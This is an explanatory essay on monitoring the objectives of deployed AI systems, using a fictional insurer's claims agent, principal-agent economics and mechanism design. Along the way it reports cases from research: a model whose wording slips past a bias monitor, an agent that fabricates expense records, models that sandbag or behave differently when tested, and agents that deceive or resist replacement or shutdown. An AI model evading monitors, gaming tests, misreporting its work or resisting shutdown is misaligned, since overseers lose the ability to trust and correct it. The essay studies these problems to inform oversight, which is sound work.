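# How organisations monitor the objectives of the AI systems they deploy, and why that monitoring is neglected

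## What does it mean to monitor the objectives of a deployed AI system?

Monitoring the objectives of a deployed AI system means gathering evidence, while the system is in use, about what it is in effect pursuing, and having the power to act on that evidence. This is needed because nobody writes down, line by line, how a modern AI model should reach a decision. The developer, the organisation that trains the model, chooses a scoring rule, and an automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, often billions of them, until the model scores well. Even if the model works very well, the developer cannot tell from those numbers what it is working towards. The sponsor, the firm or public body that deploys the system for its own purposes, usually knows even less.

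This matters more once a sponsor hands over decisions and not just drafts, as insurers have begun to do. Allianz's German pet insurance business processed 49.7% of claims fully automatically in 2025, according to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*. In Australia, the company runs seven linked AI agents (programs that take actions as well as producing text) on claims for food that spoils in a power cut. One plans the work, another checks the customer's cover, and another looks up whether there was a storm. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* credits the agents with an 80% cut in processing and settlement time. That figure is the company's own, and it measures speed, not whether the decisions are right.

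### An insurer and its claims agent

Larkfield, a fictional home insurer, has bought an AI agent that reads each claim, compares it with the policy, writes to the customer for missing documents, and then pays or declines. The operations manager who runs the department receives a bonus that depends only on how many claims are closed each quarter, including those declined.

Larkfield wants to pay valid claims promptly and in full and to refuse the rest, without losing customers or annoying its regulator. No document contains all of these aims, and Larkfield instructs the agent only to apply the policy terms, ask for missing papers, and pass any claim above €5,000 to a person.

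Training rewarded something different again. Most of it took place before Larkfield signed a contract and had nothing to do with insurance. The developer then trained the model further on Larkfield's old files, giving it a point each time its decision matched the human adjuster's. That score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the sponsor wants, and it is imperfect because adjusters make mistakes. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) finds proxies at every stage of building a system, from the definition of the task to the test data, and observes that many of them favour what is easy to measure.

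The system also has an internal objective, which is what its learned decision-making in effect pursues. Nobody at Larkfield chose this objective, and it may match the reward, the instructions, what Larkfield wants, or none of these.

### Where the idea of a learned objective comes from

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced much of the vocabulary for this last gap. It separates what a system is optimised to do from what the system itself optimises for, if it optimises for anything. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in the bottle because a human designer searched for an object that would do so, but the cap itself runs no search. A neural network might be like the cap, or it might run a search of its own, comparing possible plans against some criterion. In that case, there are two criteria. The training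 procedure selects the network using the "base objective", and the network selects its actions using the "mesa-objective" (from a Greek word for "below"). Programmers write the base objective, while the mesa-objective is whatever criterion happened to produce good scores during training.

Their toy case is an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door happens to be red. The programmers' reward is

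O_base = 1 if the agent reaches a door, 0 otherwise.

In those mazes it gives exactly the same score as

O_alt = 1 if the agent reaches something red, 0 otherwise.

In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, reaching a door and reaching something red are different goals. The agent might head for a blue door or, just as competently, for a red object, and no one could have predicted which from its training record.

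In 2019 this was a thought experiment. Hubinger and colleagues wrote that the conditions under which training produces such inner optimisers were very poorly understood, and they were unsure whether internal search was necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective.

### Why good results fit more than one objective

The red doors have an equivalent at Larkfield. Suppose that in all but 200 of 10,000 old files, valid claims had complete paperwork and invalid ones did not, and that the adjusters decided every file correctly. An agent that in effect pursues "pay the valid claims" and one that in effect pursues "pay the claims with complete paperwork" make the same decision in 9,800 files. The paperwork agent therefore scores 98%, which is enough to pass if Larkfield's pass mark is 95%.

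Then a river floods, and honest customers lose their receipts. Validity and paperwork no longer match in, say, three claims out of ten. The paperwork agent gets those three wrong, mostly by rejecting valid claims, but it still closes every file on time, so the manager's number does not change.

*Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) notes that two reward functions can produce identical outputs during training but encourage very different behaviour once conditions change, so observed behaviour alone may not reveal which one a model is optimising. Statisticians would call this an identification problem, because the data do not determine a single answer. The paper suggests working with the whole range of reward functions that fit the evidence rather than a single best guess. That is a sensible standard for a sponsor. Good monitoring would shorten the list of candidate objectives,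 but it may never reduce the list to one.

Experiments on small agents have since produced the effect. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), researchers trained agents in simulated tasks, such as "Cheese in the Corner", where an intended goal and a proxy goal often call for the same behaviour. The agents scored well under nearly every training set-up when the goals coincided. When the goals differed, some agents did badly on the intended goal but still pursued the proxy competently, although the researchers had never used the proxy as a reward.

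A later study, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is even more similar to the red doors case. It tested whether agents pursue a goal's colour or its shape after training. Agents trained to reach black objects in mazes with black walls pursued shape. Agents trained on one goal and then another kept some of their preference for the first. Larkfield's agent also had two rounds of training, first general and then specific. But a claims model is very different from an agent in a maze, and we can only guess whether it would keep earlier preferences in the same way.

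Larkfield could ask the agent what it is doing, but *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback in training is perfect. Developers can reward truthful answers only where they can check them. An agent that reports what it believes and one that reports what its evaluators would accept as true earn the same reward on every question the evaluators judge correctly. The two agents' answers differ only on questions that nobody can check, which are the ones worth asking. The proof does not show how often honesty fails in practice, which is an open empirical question.

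### Two readings of "objective"

Taken literally, an AI system's "objective" is a goal that the system represents internally and uses to choose its actions. The word can also be a summary of behavior that is consistent enough for "it pursues X" to predict what the system will do next. Hubinger and colleagues call this second sense the "behavioral objective", the goal that an observer would infer from watching the system.

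The summary reading owes much to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that treating a system as if it had beliefs and goals is often the best way to predict it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that taking this "intentional stance" makes no claim about what the system really is. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues, by contrast, that if we cannot explain a system without referring to its goals, that is at least good evidence that the goals are real. Formal theory can proceed on either view, as it does in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026).

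*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes a loan-assessment model whose trainers deliberately rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in its written summaries. The model came to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It may have planned the concealment, or it may only have acquired a habit of harsher wording, which Smith and colleagues think is more likely given how narrow the training was. A bank could decide whether to withdraw the model without knowing which explanation is right, because the model in effect discriminates either way. But the bank would need to know to predict what the model will do under a stricter monitor, since a model that planned the concealment would adapt, while one that had only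 acquired a habit might not.

Smith and colleagues think that attributing goals to current language models is difficult at best, and that at worst there may be no fact that settles whether an attribution is correct. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) argues that many studies of AI "scheming" (covert pursuit of unintended goals) use language about beliefs and desires that their findings do not support. Both cautions seem right. The term "internal objective" is compatible with them because it means only what the decision-making in effect pursues. A third possibility is that the behaviour is not coherent at all. If Larkfield's agent pays or declines the same claim depending on how the customer phrases it, there may be no objective to find, and the insurer has a reliability problem instead.

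### Who delegates to whom, and who can see what

Larkfield is made up of people who may want different things. Its owners delegate to managers, and the operations manager delegates to the AI agent. Economists describe each step as a relation between a principal, who hands over a task, and an agent, who carries it out. LaCroix gives the examples of shareholders and managers, and of citizens and their elected representatives, and extends the scheme to AI. A public body has the same chain of delegation, with citizens at the top.

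The developer is a supplier outside the chain, unless the sponsor trained the model itself. Allianz, for instance, has a partnership with the AI company Anthropic.

| Party | Has access to | Usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Owners, or citizens | Accounts, headline figures, press reports | Individual decisions; any view of how the manager checks them |
| Operations manager, or head of a public office | Claims closed, complaints, and the agent's logs if she opens them | The training reward; the inside of the model |
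| Developer | Training data, reward, the inside of the model | The sponsor's case files; what became of the customers |
| AI agent | The claim file, the policy, its instructions | Whatever the sponsor wanted and did not write down |

The evidence about the internal objective is split between the developer, which has the model, and the sponsor, which has the record of what the model did in real cases. Combining the two takes cooperation. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), compiled for the US standards agency NIST, lists poor sharing of information about model components among the obstacles to monitoring.

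Customers appear nowhere in the chain, although the errors harm them. LaCroix argues more generally that a system can be well aligned with the people who run it but badly aligned with the people it affects. A flood victim whose claim was wrongly declined has stronger evidence than anyone else in the story that something is wrong, but only about one claim.

### Testing, monitoring, and what to monitor

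Larkfield's trial on 10,000 old files was a test, because it took place before release, on cases with known answers, and no customer's money depended on it. Monitoring begins when the agent starts handling real claims and payments. A test cannot replace monitoring, because conditions change (the old files did not include the flood) and because, as Rao and colleagues mention, some models can detect an evaluation and may behave differently in one. Monitoring also requires somebody who can intervene, so storing every log is not enough if nobody at Larkfield has the authority to suspend the agent.

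The easiest thing for a sponsor to monitor is an agent's output, such as claims closed, sums paid or complaints received. A sponsor can also monitor conduct, meaning how the agent got there, including which documents it opened and what it did when a step failed. BCG's *What Happens When AI Stops Asking Permission* (2025) retells an incident from researchers at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon that shows the difference. An AI agent was asked to turn expense receipts into a spreadsheet. When it could not process them, it filled the spreadsheet with plausible records, including invented restaurant names. Anyone who looked only at the output would have seen a finished spreadsheet. To detect the invention, someone would have to compare the entries with the receipts or follow the agent's steps. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* makes the same criticism of pass/fail scores, which can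 hide safety-relevant behaviour along the way.

Monitoring objectives goes beyond monitoring conduct because the objectives have to be inferred. One invented restaurant does not establish whether the agent in effect pursues files that look finished or merely failed on a hard case. To find out, a sponsor has to look at cases where the candidate objectives predict different decisions. At Larkfield, these are valid claims without receipts and bogus claims with perfect ones. A random sample of ordinary files would contain few of either, so the manager could carefully review hundreds of decisions and learn almost nothing about the objective.

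Larkfield can therefore fail to know the system's objective in two ways. The manager may be unable to determine it, because she reads the logs, pulls out the flood claims and questions the developer, and the evidence still fits several explanations. Or she may not look. An afternoon's reading would have revealed the pattern in the flood claims, but nobody did it because the closure figures were fine. The owners would find it hard to tell these failures apart, since in both cases the manager can truthfully report that she knows of no problem. They need different remedies, though, because better instruments mainly help a sponsor that is already trying to monitor the system. The two failures can also reinforce each other, since a manager who expects the evidence to be inconclusive has one more reason not to read it.

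## How far is an AI system like an employee or contractor whose interests differ from its employer's?

Long before AI, employers relied on workers who might want something different from them and whose knowledge and actions they could not fully observe. Economists study this as the principal-agent problem, where the employer is the principal and the worker is the agent. The theory is useful here because it offers a way to calculate how much the principal loses by lacking information about the agent. Economists, lawyers and AI researchers disagree about how much of the theory applies when the agent is software.

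### What an employer pays for not seeing

Suppose Larkfield paid freelance adjusters by the file before it bought the AI agent (the figures are invented). A careful adjuster reaches the right decision 90% of the time and a careless one 60%. The adjuster values the extra effort of being careful at €6 per file, and a right decision is worth €100 to Larkfield. If Larkfield could watch her work, it would pay her €6 for each file she handled carefully and keep €90 − €6 = €84 on average.

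It cannot watch her, which economists call hidden action or "moral hazard". A flat fee of €6 would not work, because she could collect it without taking any care. Larkfield can instead pay a bonus b for each decision that later proves right. She will then be careful only if

0.9b − 6 ≥ 0.6b, which means b ≥ 20.

With a bonus of €20, she expects to earn €18 a file, €12 more than the cost of her effort. That €12 is an agency rent, which is what the agent gains from the principal's ignorance. Larkfield keeps €72, still more than the €60 it would get from careless work at no pay. The rent also depends on Larkfield being unable to fine her for wrong decisions, since it could use fines to recover the €12.

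The value of monitoring can be calculated in the same way. A supervisor who could see whether the adjuster was careful would save Larkfield €12 a file, so the supervisor is worth hiring at €5 a file but not at €15. A sensible principal therefore leaves some conduct unmonitored, and a gap in monitoring does not by itself prove neglect.

The principal may also not know what the agent is like before hiring it, a problem called hidden type, or "adverse selection". Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) illustrate it with used cars in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*. Sellers know which cars are defective but buyers do not, so buyers will not pay extra for quality, and the owners of good cars stop selling.

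Larkfield's claims agent has a version of each problem, but in different proportions. Its actions are easier to see than a person's. Kolt (2025) points out in *Governing AI Agents* that developers can design AI agents to record their activities automatically, whereas no human adjuster writes down every document she opens. Most of the effort of monitoring goes into reading those records and working out what they mean.

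Hidden type is a worse problem. The agent's type includes its internal objective, which even the developer may not know, so Larkfield might not get an accurate answer from the developer however much it paid.

An AI agent collects almost no rent. One that in effect pursues complete paperwork gains nothing when it declines a flood victim's claim. Rauba and colleagues' broader term "agency loss", meaning the gap between the outcome a principal intended and the one it gets, fits this case better. Any rent is more likely to go to the developer, who can skimp on testing that Larkfield cannot observe, or to the manager, who collects her bonus either way.

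### Gaps in contracts and gaps in rewards

In theory, a principal could remove the conflict with a complete contract, which fixes the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance, but nobody can write one. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019) argue that reward functions are incomplete for much the same reasons as contracts. People do not foresee every case, as Larkfield did not foresee the flood, and thinking through the cases they do foresee takes time and money. A contract cannot usefully mention things that no court could verify, just as a developer cannot reward something that no known method can teach. Sometimes people leave a gap deliberately because they expect to know more later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that a misspecified reward is a basic feature of the problem and not merely the result of bad engineering.

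A difference in interests can matter even if the AI system isn't plotting against anyone. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call a system "weakly strategic" if it performs well according to its own reward where that reward differs from what people value, and the paperwork agent only needs to be strategic in this sense. They call systems "strongly strategic" if they might resist a change to their reward or evade being shut down, and they describe their own suggestions about these systems as more speculative.

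Human contracts have gaps too, yet most work. To explain why, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use an example from earlier work on AI accidents, in which a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room. When a vase later appears in its path, the robot knocks it over, because it earns points only for moving boxes. A person paid only for moving boxes would walk around the vase, because her contract has implied terms that nobody wrote down and she knows roughly what would happen if she broke them. A court might make her pay for the vase, her employer might fire her, her reputation might suffer, and she might feel ashamed.

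Nobody could list these terms in advance either. If the boxes hold equipment for trauma patients, the vase hardly matters, unless the patients regard it as sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore think that an AI system would need to predict what a community would condemn and have a built-in penalty for doing it. They doubt that outside penalties such as damages or a lost reputation would transfer to AI, but they see a natural counterpart to guilt in having a developer make the system count a loss for any action it predicts people would judge wrongful.

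That was in 2019, and language models have since learned from enormous amounts of human writing. If asked, Larkfield's agent could probably explain why nobody should demand receipts from people whose kitchen has flooded. But the proposal requires the system's prediction of the norm to influence how it acts, too. The expense-report agent in BCG's account invented restaurants, even though it is well known that people disapprove of faked expenses.

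The law also fills some gaps, but only by influencing people. Kolt notes that the common law of agency requires a human agent to interpret instructions reasonably and, in some circumstances, to ask. An adjuster handling her first flood claims would probably call her supervisor. If Larkfield's AI agent declines the claims instead, a court can order Larkfield to pay. That gives Larkfield a reason to correct the agent, but doesn't give the agent any reason to behave differently.

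### What happens when a system pursues an incomplete proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that, under certain conditions, the harm from a gap between an AI system's objectives and those of the organisation deploying it has no limit.

The model describes the world by L attributes, all of which the principal values, so her utility U rises with each of them. Resources are scarce, so a state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the constraint function C also rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a minimum value. The machine receives a proxy for U that rises with some of the attributes and ignores the rest, and it increases this proxy towards its highest feasible value. U, C and the proxy are all continuous.

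If the process settles down, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. This is because the machine can slightly reduce any missing attribute that is still above its minimum and use the freed resources to increase one that the proxy includes.

Whether this ruins the principal depends on a further condition. For every utility level u, the set

{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

must be compact, meaning closed and bounded. Roughly, nobody can keep trading one attribute for another forever while staying within the resource limit and keeping utility at u or above. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition is equivalent to the following. Take any such incomplete proxy, any missing attribute, and any level u, however low. If the floor on that attribute is low enough, optimising the proxy will eventually bring the principal's utility down to u or below.

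A small example from Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, makes this easier to see. Neth's two attributes are happiness and beauty, but for Larkfield they could be speed (x) and fairness (y). Utility is x + y, neither attribute can fall below 0, and the resource limit is

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

Larkfield's utility is highest, at 6.64, with about 3.32 each of speed and fairness. Suppose it starts with 3 of each, for a utility of 6, and rewards only speed. The agent then raises speed to about 4.25 and cuts fairness to 0, so utility falls to 4.25. If fairness could fall to −10, the agent would cut it by another ten units to raise speed only to 4.32, and utility would fall to about −5.68.

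The floor can also keep the principal from ending up worse off. Starting from 2 of each, Larkfield's utility rises from 4 to 4.25 even though fairness has gone to zero. This is the basis for one of Neth's objections, that the theorem shows harm only where a neglected attribute can fall far enough, and in practice it might not. He also objects that the compactness condition excludes every utility function with a lowest level, although a proxy can do damage even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. The theorem also doesn't show how soon the harm would occur. According to the NeurIPS meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), the paper that presents the theorem, reviewers were also concerned about the work's applicability to current real-world settings.

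Applying the theorem to Larkfield raises two more problems. The agent's training score measures agreement with past adjusters, which usually goes along with the things Larkfield wants but is not a subset of them. The theorem also describes a machine that maximises its proxy, whereas a trained system may in effect pursue something else, or may not optimise very hard. The result is better read as a warning about strong optimisation than as a forecast for a claims department.

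For monitoring, how outcomes change over time matters more than where they end up. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a content-recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but reward only the first two. The designers' utility rises at first, then levels off and falls below where it started. The same happens whichever two attributes the proxy includes. Reviewers in the early months would therefore judge the system a success. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the principal can, at least in theory, end up better off by regularly revising the proxy in response to the current state of the world, which requires someone to check that state.

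### Pay, dismissal and loyalty

Larkfield can deal with a bad adjuster by changing her pay, penalising her or dismissing her. Kolt argues that such remedies suit AI agents badly. A bonus works on people because they want money, but an AI agent does not want money unless somebody designs it to. Doing so could backfire, because an agent that cared about its own resources would have the conflict of interest that employers try to remove. Fines and a damaged reputation do not deter AI agents either. Kolt adds that incentives often address the wrong fault, because an AI agent that mishandles an unfamiliar case may lack competence rather than motivation.

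Dismissal applies better to AI agents, since Larkfield can switch the agent off. Kolt warns that this may be disruptive once important work depends on the agent, and that some agents may become capable of resisting it. A replacement running the same model would also make the same mistakes. Monitoring is harder too when one model handles every file. A manager with forty adjusters can spot one who rejects too many flood claims by looking at the other thirty-nine, but has nothing to compare the model with.

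Unlike any employer of people, a developer can retrain its agent, changing what the agent in effect pursues instead of paying it to act against its inclinations. This is the largest difference between the two cases, and it favours AI. But the sponsor often cannot retrain the agent, and the developer has to use another incomplete reward to do so.

The law also places human agents under a duty of loyalty, so they may not, for example, help a competitor or use the principal's confidential information for their own purposes. Kolt finds only limited, though growing, evidence that current AI agents pursue interests of their own. But the companies that build them have commercial interests, and an agent might use a client's confidential data to train new models that the client never asked for. Kolt thinks AI agents need a duty of loyalty, but he accepts that translating it for them is, on some level,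 the same task as aligning them. Under one proposal he discusses, an agent would be presumed disloyal until it explains how its actions serve the user. That would help only if the explanation were honest, and the proof by Friedl and colleagues shows why feedback on behaviour cannot guarantee honesty.

Monitoring also becomes harder. Kolt cites the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price, who find it circular to ask people to supervise systems meant to outperform them. Other AI agents could monitor these systems fast enough, but they could have the same faults.

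### How large can the losses get?

In the standard economic model, an employer who understands her situation cannot expect to end up worse off by hiring someone, because she can always choose not to hire. In 2019, the AI researcher Paul Christiano and the economist Robin Hanson began debating whether this result extends to AI.

Christiano described a future in which AI systems get better and better at pursuing measurable proxies, some of them come to seek influence, and people gradually lose control over society's direction. Hanson took this as an extreme claim about agency failure. He pointed out that economists usually model agents who reason perfectly, and that those models do not produce ruinous losses. He asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch hiring advisers, and argued that it is far from obvious that cleverer advisers would leave the child worse off.

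Christiano replied that the principal in the same models is also perfectly clever. He expected a less able principal to incur losses like those that arise when an agent has better information. The young monarch also suffers when a neighbouring kingdom gets cleverer advisers, because she then has to defer more and more to her own advisers to keep up. Hanson answered that economists have some models with a limited principal and a perfectly rational agent, and that these don't show huge losses either. He said that anyone who expected such losses should produce a model that generates them.

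Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson then searched the economic literature and consulted specialists in contract theory. They found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Christiano also told them that his scenario did not require unusually large rents. In it, AI systems would collect ordinary rents while they worked, and the serious loss would come later, when they used what they had accumulated. Carlier and Davidson compare this to an employee who saves her wages, buys a gun and shoots her employer. The employer is gravely harmed, but economists would not count the harm as an agency rent. The theory is therefore consistent with ordinary losses from delegating to AI, but it offers little insight into what happens once the delegation itself has broken down.

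Carlier and Davidson found a similar gap for accidents. Nearly all the models assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, but the worry about accidents is that she does not. Hanson objected that critics can call any theory's assumptions unproven, and he thought that those who expect AI to be the exception should have to make the case for it. He is right that nobody in the exchange showed that intelligence alone makes an agent more dangerous. But Carlier and Davidson have the stronger argument about unforeseen actions, because a model that assumes there are none cannot be evidence that they are rare.

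Most of Larkfield's likely losses are ordinary, such as paying invalid claims and declining valid ones. The theory is a reasonable guide to how much Larkfield should spend on finding them, but it would be a poor one for dealing with an agent that kept using the payment system after Larkfield had tried to shut the agent down.

### Several agents and several principals

Many organisations now use groups of AI agents, like the seven that handle spoiled-food claims at Allianz in Australia. Rauba and colleagues argue that such a group has principal-agent problems of its own, because a supervising agent hands out subtasks and combines the answers. They say the supervisor lacks information for three reasons: each agent works from a limited amount of text that the others do not automatically see, the supervisor cannot tell from another agent's internal numbers how it makes decisions, and an agent's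 explanation may leave out the reasoning that produced its answer. In a system like Allianz's, a planning agent might receive the words "storm confirmed" without learning which town the weather agent had looked up.

This half of the argument is convincing, although a sponsor can reduce the problem by storing what every agent read and wrote. The other half is that the agents' goals differ from the sponsor's. To support this, Rauba and colleagues rely on experiments, many of them simulations, in which language models deceived people or acted against them, for instance when facing replacement. It is much less clear whether agents that look up weather reports have goals of their own. If they do not, the wrong town is simply an error, and testing and cross-checking would help more than the incentive schemes economists design for self-interested agents.

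LaCroix takes nearly the opposite view of where the conflict comes from. He argues that an AI agent, unlike a person, brings no values of its own to a job and has only the objective function that somebody programmed. In his view, the conflict arises because nobody can specify that function completely and correctly. This explanation fits Larkfield better than talk of scheming does, but LaCroix assumes that the agent's objective is the programmed one, and so ignores the possibility that training produces a different internal objective.

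His main contribution is to sort misalignment along three axes: how well the system's formal target captures what the principal wants (objectives), how well people can observe and check what the system does (information), and whose interests count (principals). Progress on one axis does not guarantee progress on another, and problems on one can make the others worse. In predictive policing, for example, when a system is trained on biased arrest records, the records are a poor proxy for crime and help to conceal the bias, and the communities that suffer most have the least power to correct it.

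The simple model of one adjuster and one insurer leaves out the principals axis, which changes what monitoring is for. LaCroix would ask whether Larkfield's agent is aligned enough, for whom, and what is given up to achieve that. An agent that quickly declines every claim without a receipt is almost perfectly aligned by the standard of the operations manager's bonus. The owners may find it acceptable until customers leave or the regulator calls, but for the flood victims it was never aligned at all. The manager decides which of these standards the monitoring applies, and she is herself an agent whose interests may differ from the owners'.

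## Can incentives make up for not knowing what the system wants?

An auctioneer does not know what each bidder would pay for a painting, but she can choose rules that give bidders an incentive to bid honestly. Economists call designing such rules mechanism design. Bergemann and colleagues apply it to AI agents. They point out that an auctioneer can raise money without understanding how the human brain produces choices, and they hope to shape the behaviour of AI systems in the same way. For Larkfield, this would mean finding tests, permissions and rewards that lead the claims agent to pay the right amounts whatever its internal objective is.

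In theory, a sponsor can often limit the damage from an AI system's objective without knowing what it is. Removing all the damage usually requires a person or another AI system to find out what the objective is.

### Agents of unknown type

In the model, an agent's type has four parts: the actions it can take, its preferences, its beliefs about the world, and the quality of the information it will receive on the job. The sponsor is unsure about these, and it commits in advance to a rule for how its observations before deployment will determine the agent's permissions and rewards afterwards. Almost anything can count as an observation, including test scores, behaviour in training, actions the agent submits for approval and its record in a trial period.

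Bergemann and colleagues distinguish two meanings of an AI system's "preferences": literal preferences are whatever training reinforced, and "as if" preferences are a summary of the system's choices. The as-if reading works only if those choices are stable enough that the system appears to be maximising something.

Even behaviour that looks like strategic lying can arise without a plan. If developers retrain the systems they catch misbehaving and keep the ones they don't catch, they will end up with systems that misbehave only when oversight is weak.

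The model assumes that an agent can hide its abilities but cannot fake them. An agent that can settle complicated claims could get them wrong on purpose, which AI researchers call sandbagging, while an agent that can't settle them will fail the test however hard it tries. There is evidence that agents can hide abilities. In experiments that Bergemann and colleagues cite, AI models strategically underperformed when told that a high score would lead to restrictions. But either half of the assumption can fail. An agent that saw the test cases during training might pass without having the ability, and injecting a little noise into an AI model may expose abilities it was hiding.

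From this assumption they prove a "revelation principle", which says that whatever outcome an arrangement of tests, permissions and rewards would produce, given how each type of agent would respond, a simpler arrangement always produces the same one. In the simpler arrangement, the agent reports its type, the sponsor recommends what to do, and the agent does best by reporting honestly and obeying. A theorist can therefore work out the limits of every possible arrangement by studying only the honest ones, though the principle does not predict that AI systems will be honest. Because the agent acts after it reports, the arrangement must also deter it from both understating its abilities and then disobeying.

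### What a ceiling on payments can do

Suppose a customer's damage is s, which is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, where 1 is the largest possible damage. The agent sees s, but Larkfield does not. The agent pays an amount a, and Larkfield's loss is (a − s)², so one large mistake is worse than several small ones that add up to the same total. The agent prefers to pay s + b, where b is its bias. If b = 0.2, it prefers to overpay every claim by 0.2.

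If Larkfield lets the agent choose freely, every payment is wrong by 0.2 and the loss is 0.2² = 0.04. If it ignores the agent and pays 0.5 on every claim, the average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. The biased agent is therefore worth using, because it has information that Larkfield lacks. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, 2026) draws a similar conclusion more generally: trusting an agent with every possible problem requires near-perfect alignment, but trusting it in one particular context can be worthwhile even when it is significantly misaligned.

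Larkfield can do better by setting a ceiling c on payments. The agent then pays s + b on claims where s is below c − b, and pays c on all the others. The average loss is

L(c) = b²(c − b) + [(1 − c)³ + b³]/3.

The first term covers the claims that the agent overpays by b. The second covers the claims where the ceiling binds, and comes from adding up (c − s)² for s between c − b and 1. Raising the ceiling slightly changes the loss at the rate b² − (1 − c)², which is zero when c = 1 − b. For b = 0.2, the best ceiling is 0.8, and the loss is

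0.04 × 0.6 + (0.008 + 0.008)/3 ≈ 0.029.

So the ceiling removes about a quarter of the loss from free choice, although customers with damage above 0.8 now receive too little.

### When a test of ability also tests alignment

Larkfield might set the ceiling based on an agent's test results. Bergemann and colleagues show that whether this helps depends on how bias and ability are related.

Suppose that Larkfield's agent is equally likely to be weak, and unable to handle payments above 0.7, or strong, and able to handle any payment. In the first case, the strong agent is less biased, with b = 0.1, while the weak agent has b = 0.4. Larkfield wants a ceiling of 0.9 for the strong agent and 0.6 for the weak one. The weak agent would prefer the higher ceiling but cannot pass the test required for it, and the strong agent has no reason to fail on purpose. Larkfield therefore does as well as if it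 had known the agent's ability and bias from the start.

If the biases are swapped, Larkfield wants to hold the strong agent to 0.6 and let the weak one go up to 0.7. But the strong agent can fail the test on purpose to get the higher ceiling. Larkfield can remove this incentive only by never lowering the ceiling for an agent that shows more ability. Its best option is then to set a ceiling of 0.7 for both, which it could have done without a test.

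Developers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have policies that tie deployment to measured capabilities, which Bergemann and colleagues treat as mechanisms of this kind. But they assume the sponsor already knows how bias changes with ability. An insurer has no obvious way to know this, and if it guesses wrong, its test results could lead it to trust the wrong agent.

### What learning the bias is worth

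Suppose instead that every possible agent is fully capable, and that b is either 0 or 0.4 with equal probability. The average bias is still 0.2.

| What Larkfield does | Loss if b is certainly 0.2 | Average loss if b is 0 or 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Pays 0.5 on every claim | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Lets the agent choose freely | 0.040 | 0.080 |
| Sets the best single ceiling | 0.029 | 0.044 |
| Learns b, then sets a ceiling | 0.029 | 0.037 |
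| Learns b, then corrects the agent's reward | 0 | 0 |

Asking the agent for its bias would not help, because more biased agents want looser ceilings, Larkfield wants to give them tighter ones, and any agent here can imitate any other. Bergemann and colleagues prove that in this situation a single ceiling is at least as good as any menu of permissions, as long as no possible bias is too large. The best ceiling is 1 minus the square root of the average of b², which is about 0.72 here.

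If Larkfield could learn b from independent evidence, it would leave the unbiased agent unrestricted and cap the biased one at 0.6. This would reduce the average loss from 0.044 to 0.037, about a seventh. The reduction is modest because Larkfield can use the knowledge only to move a ceiling. If it could also change the agent's reward, it could subtract 2ba from the payoff. The agent would then maximise −(a − s − b)² − 2ba, which is highest at a = s, so the loss would disappear.

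Bergemann and colleagues also compare ways of training an agent by the average bias each produces and the variance around that average. They call low variance "interpretability", a broader use of the word than usual, though studying a model's internals would be one way to achieve it.

Average bias and variance are substitutes when Larkfield sets the ceiling, because only the sum of the squared average and the variance matters. An agent whose bias is known to be 0.283 gets the same ceiling as one whose bias is equally likely to be 0 or 0.4. But alignment and interpretability are complements, because improving one makes the other worth more. Removing the uncertainty reduces the loss from 0.044 to 0.029 when the average bias is 0.2 (possible biases of 0 and 0.4), but only from 0.057 to 0.054 when the average is 0.3 (possible biases of 0.1 and 0.5). A better-aligned agent gets a looser ceiling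 and so has more freedom to act, which makes certainty about its bias more valuable.

When the average bias is high enough, uncertainty can even help, because some agents will have little bias and make good use of their freedom, while the ceiling limits the damage from the rest. Larkfield still gains nothing by staying ignorant about the agent it has bought, since learning that agent's bias cannot make the best ceiling any worse.

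### A weaker system as the monitor

Larkfield might learn the bias from another AI system that acts as a monitor. In the version Bergemann and colleagues study, the monitor cannot assess the claims itself, but it can detect the claims agent's bias, for instance by reading its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts). The monitor may also be biased.

Suppose the monitor is biased towards overpaying by 0.1. Larkfield could let it approve or reject the agent, with a standard payment of 0.5 on every claim if it rejects. Larkfield could instead let the monitor choose which payments to allow, or let it set the agent's rewards. Each step gives the monitor more power, which never leaves the monitor worse off but can leave Larkfield worse off. If the claims agent has no bias, Larkfield's loss is 0 under approval, about 0.003 when the monitor sets permissions and 0.01 when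 it sets rewards, because the monitor's own bias affects the payments. If the agent's bias is 0.2, the losses are 0.04, 0.035 and 0.01, so the extra power is worth granting. How much power to give the monitor depends on which of the two systems Larkfield has more reason to worry about.

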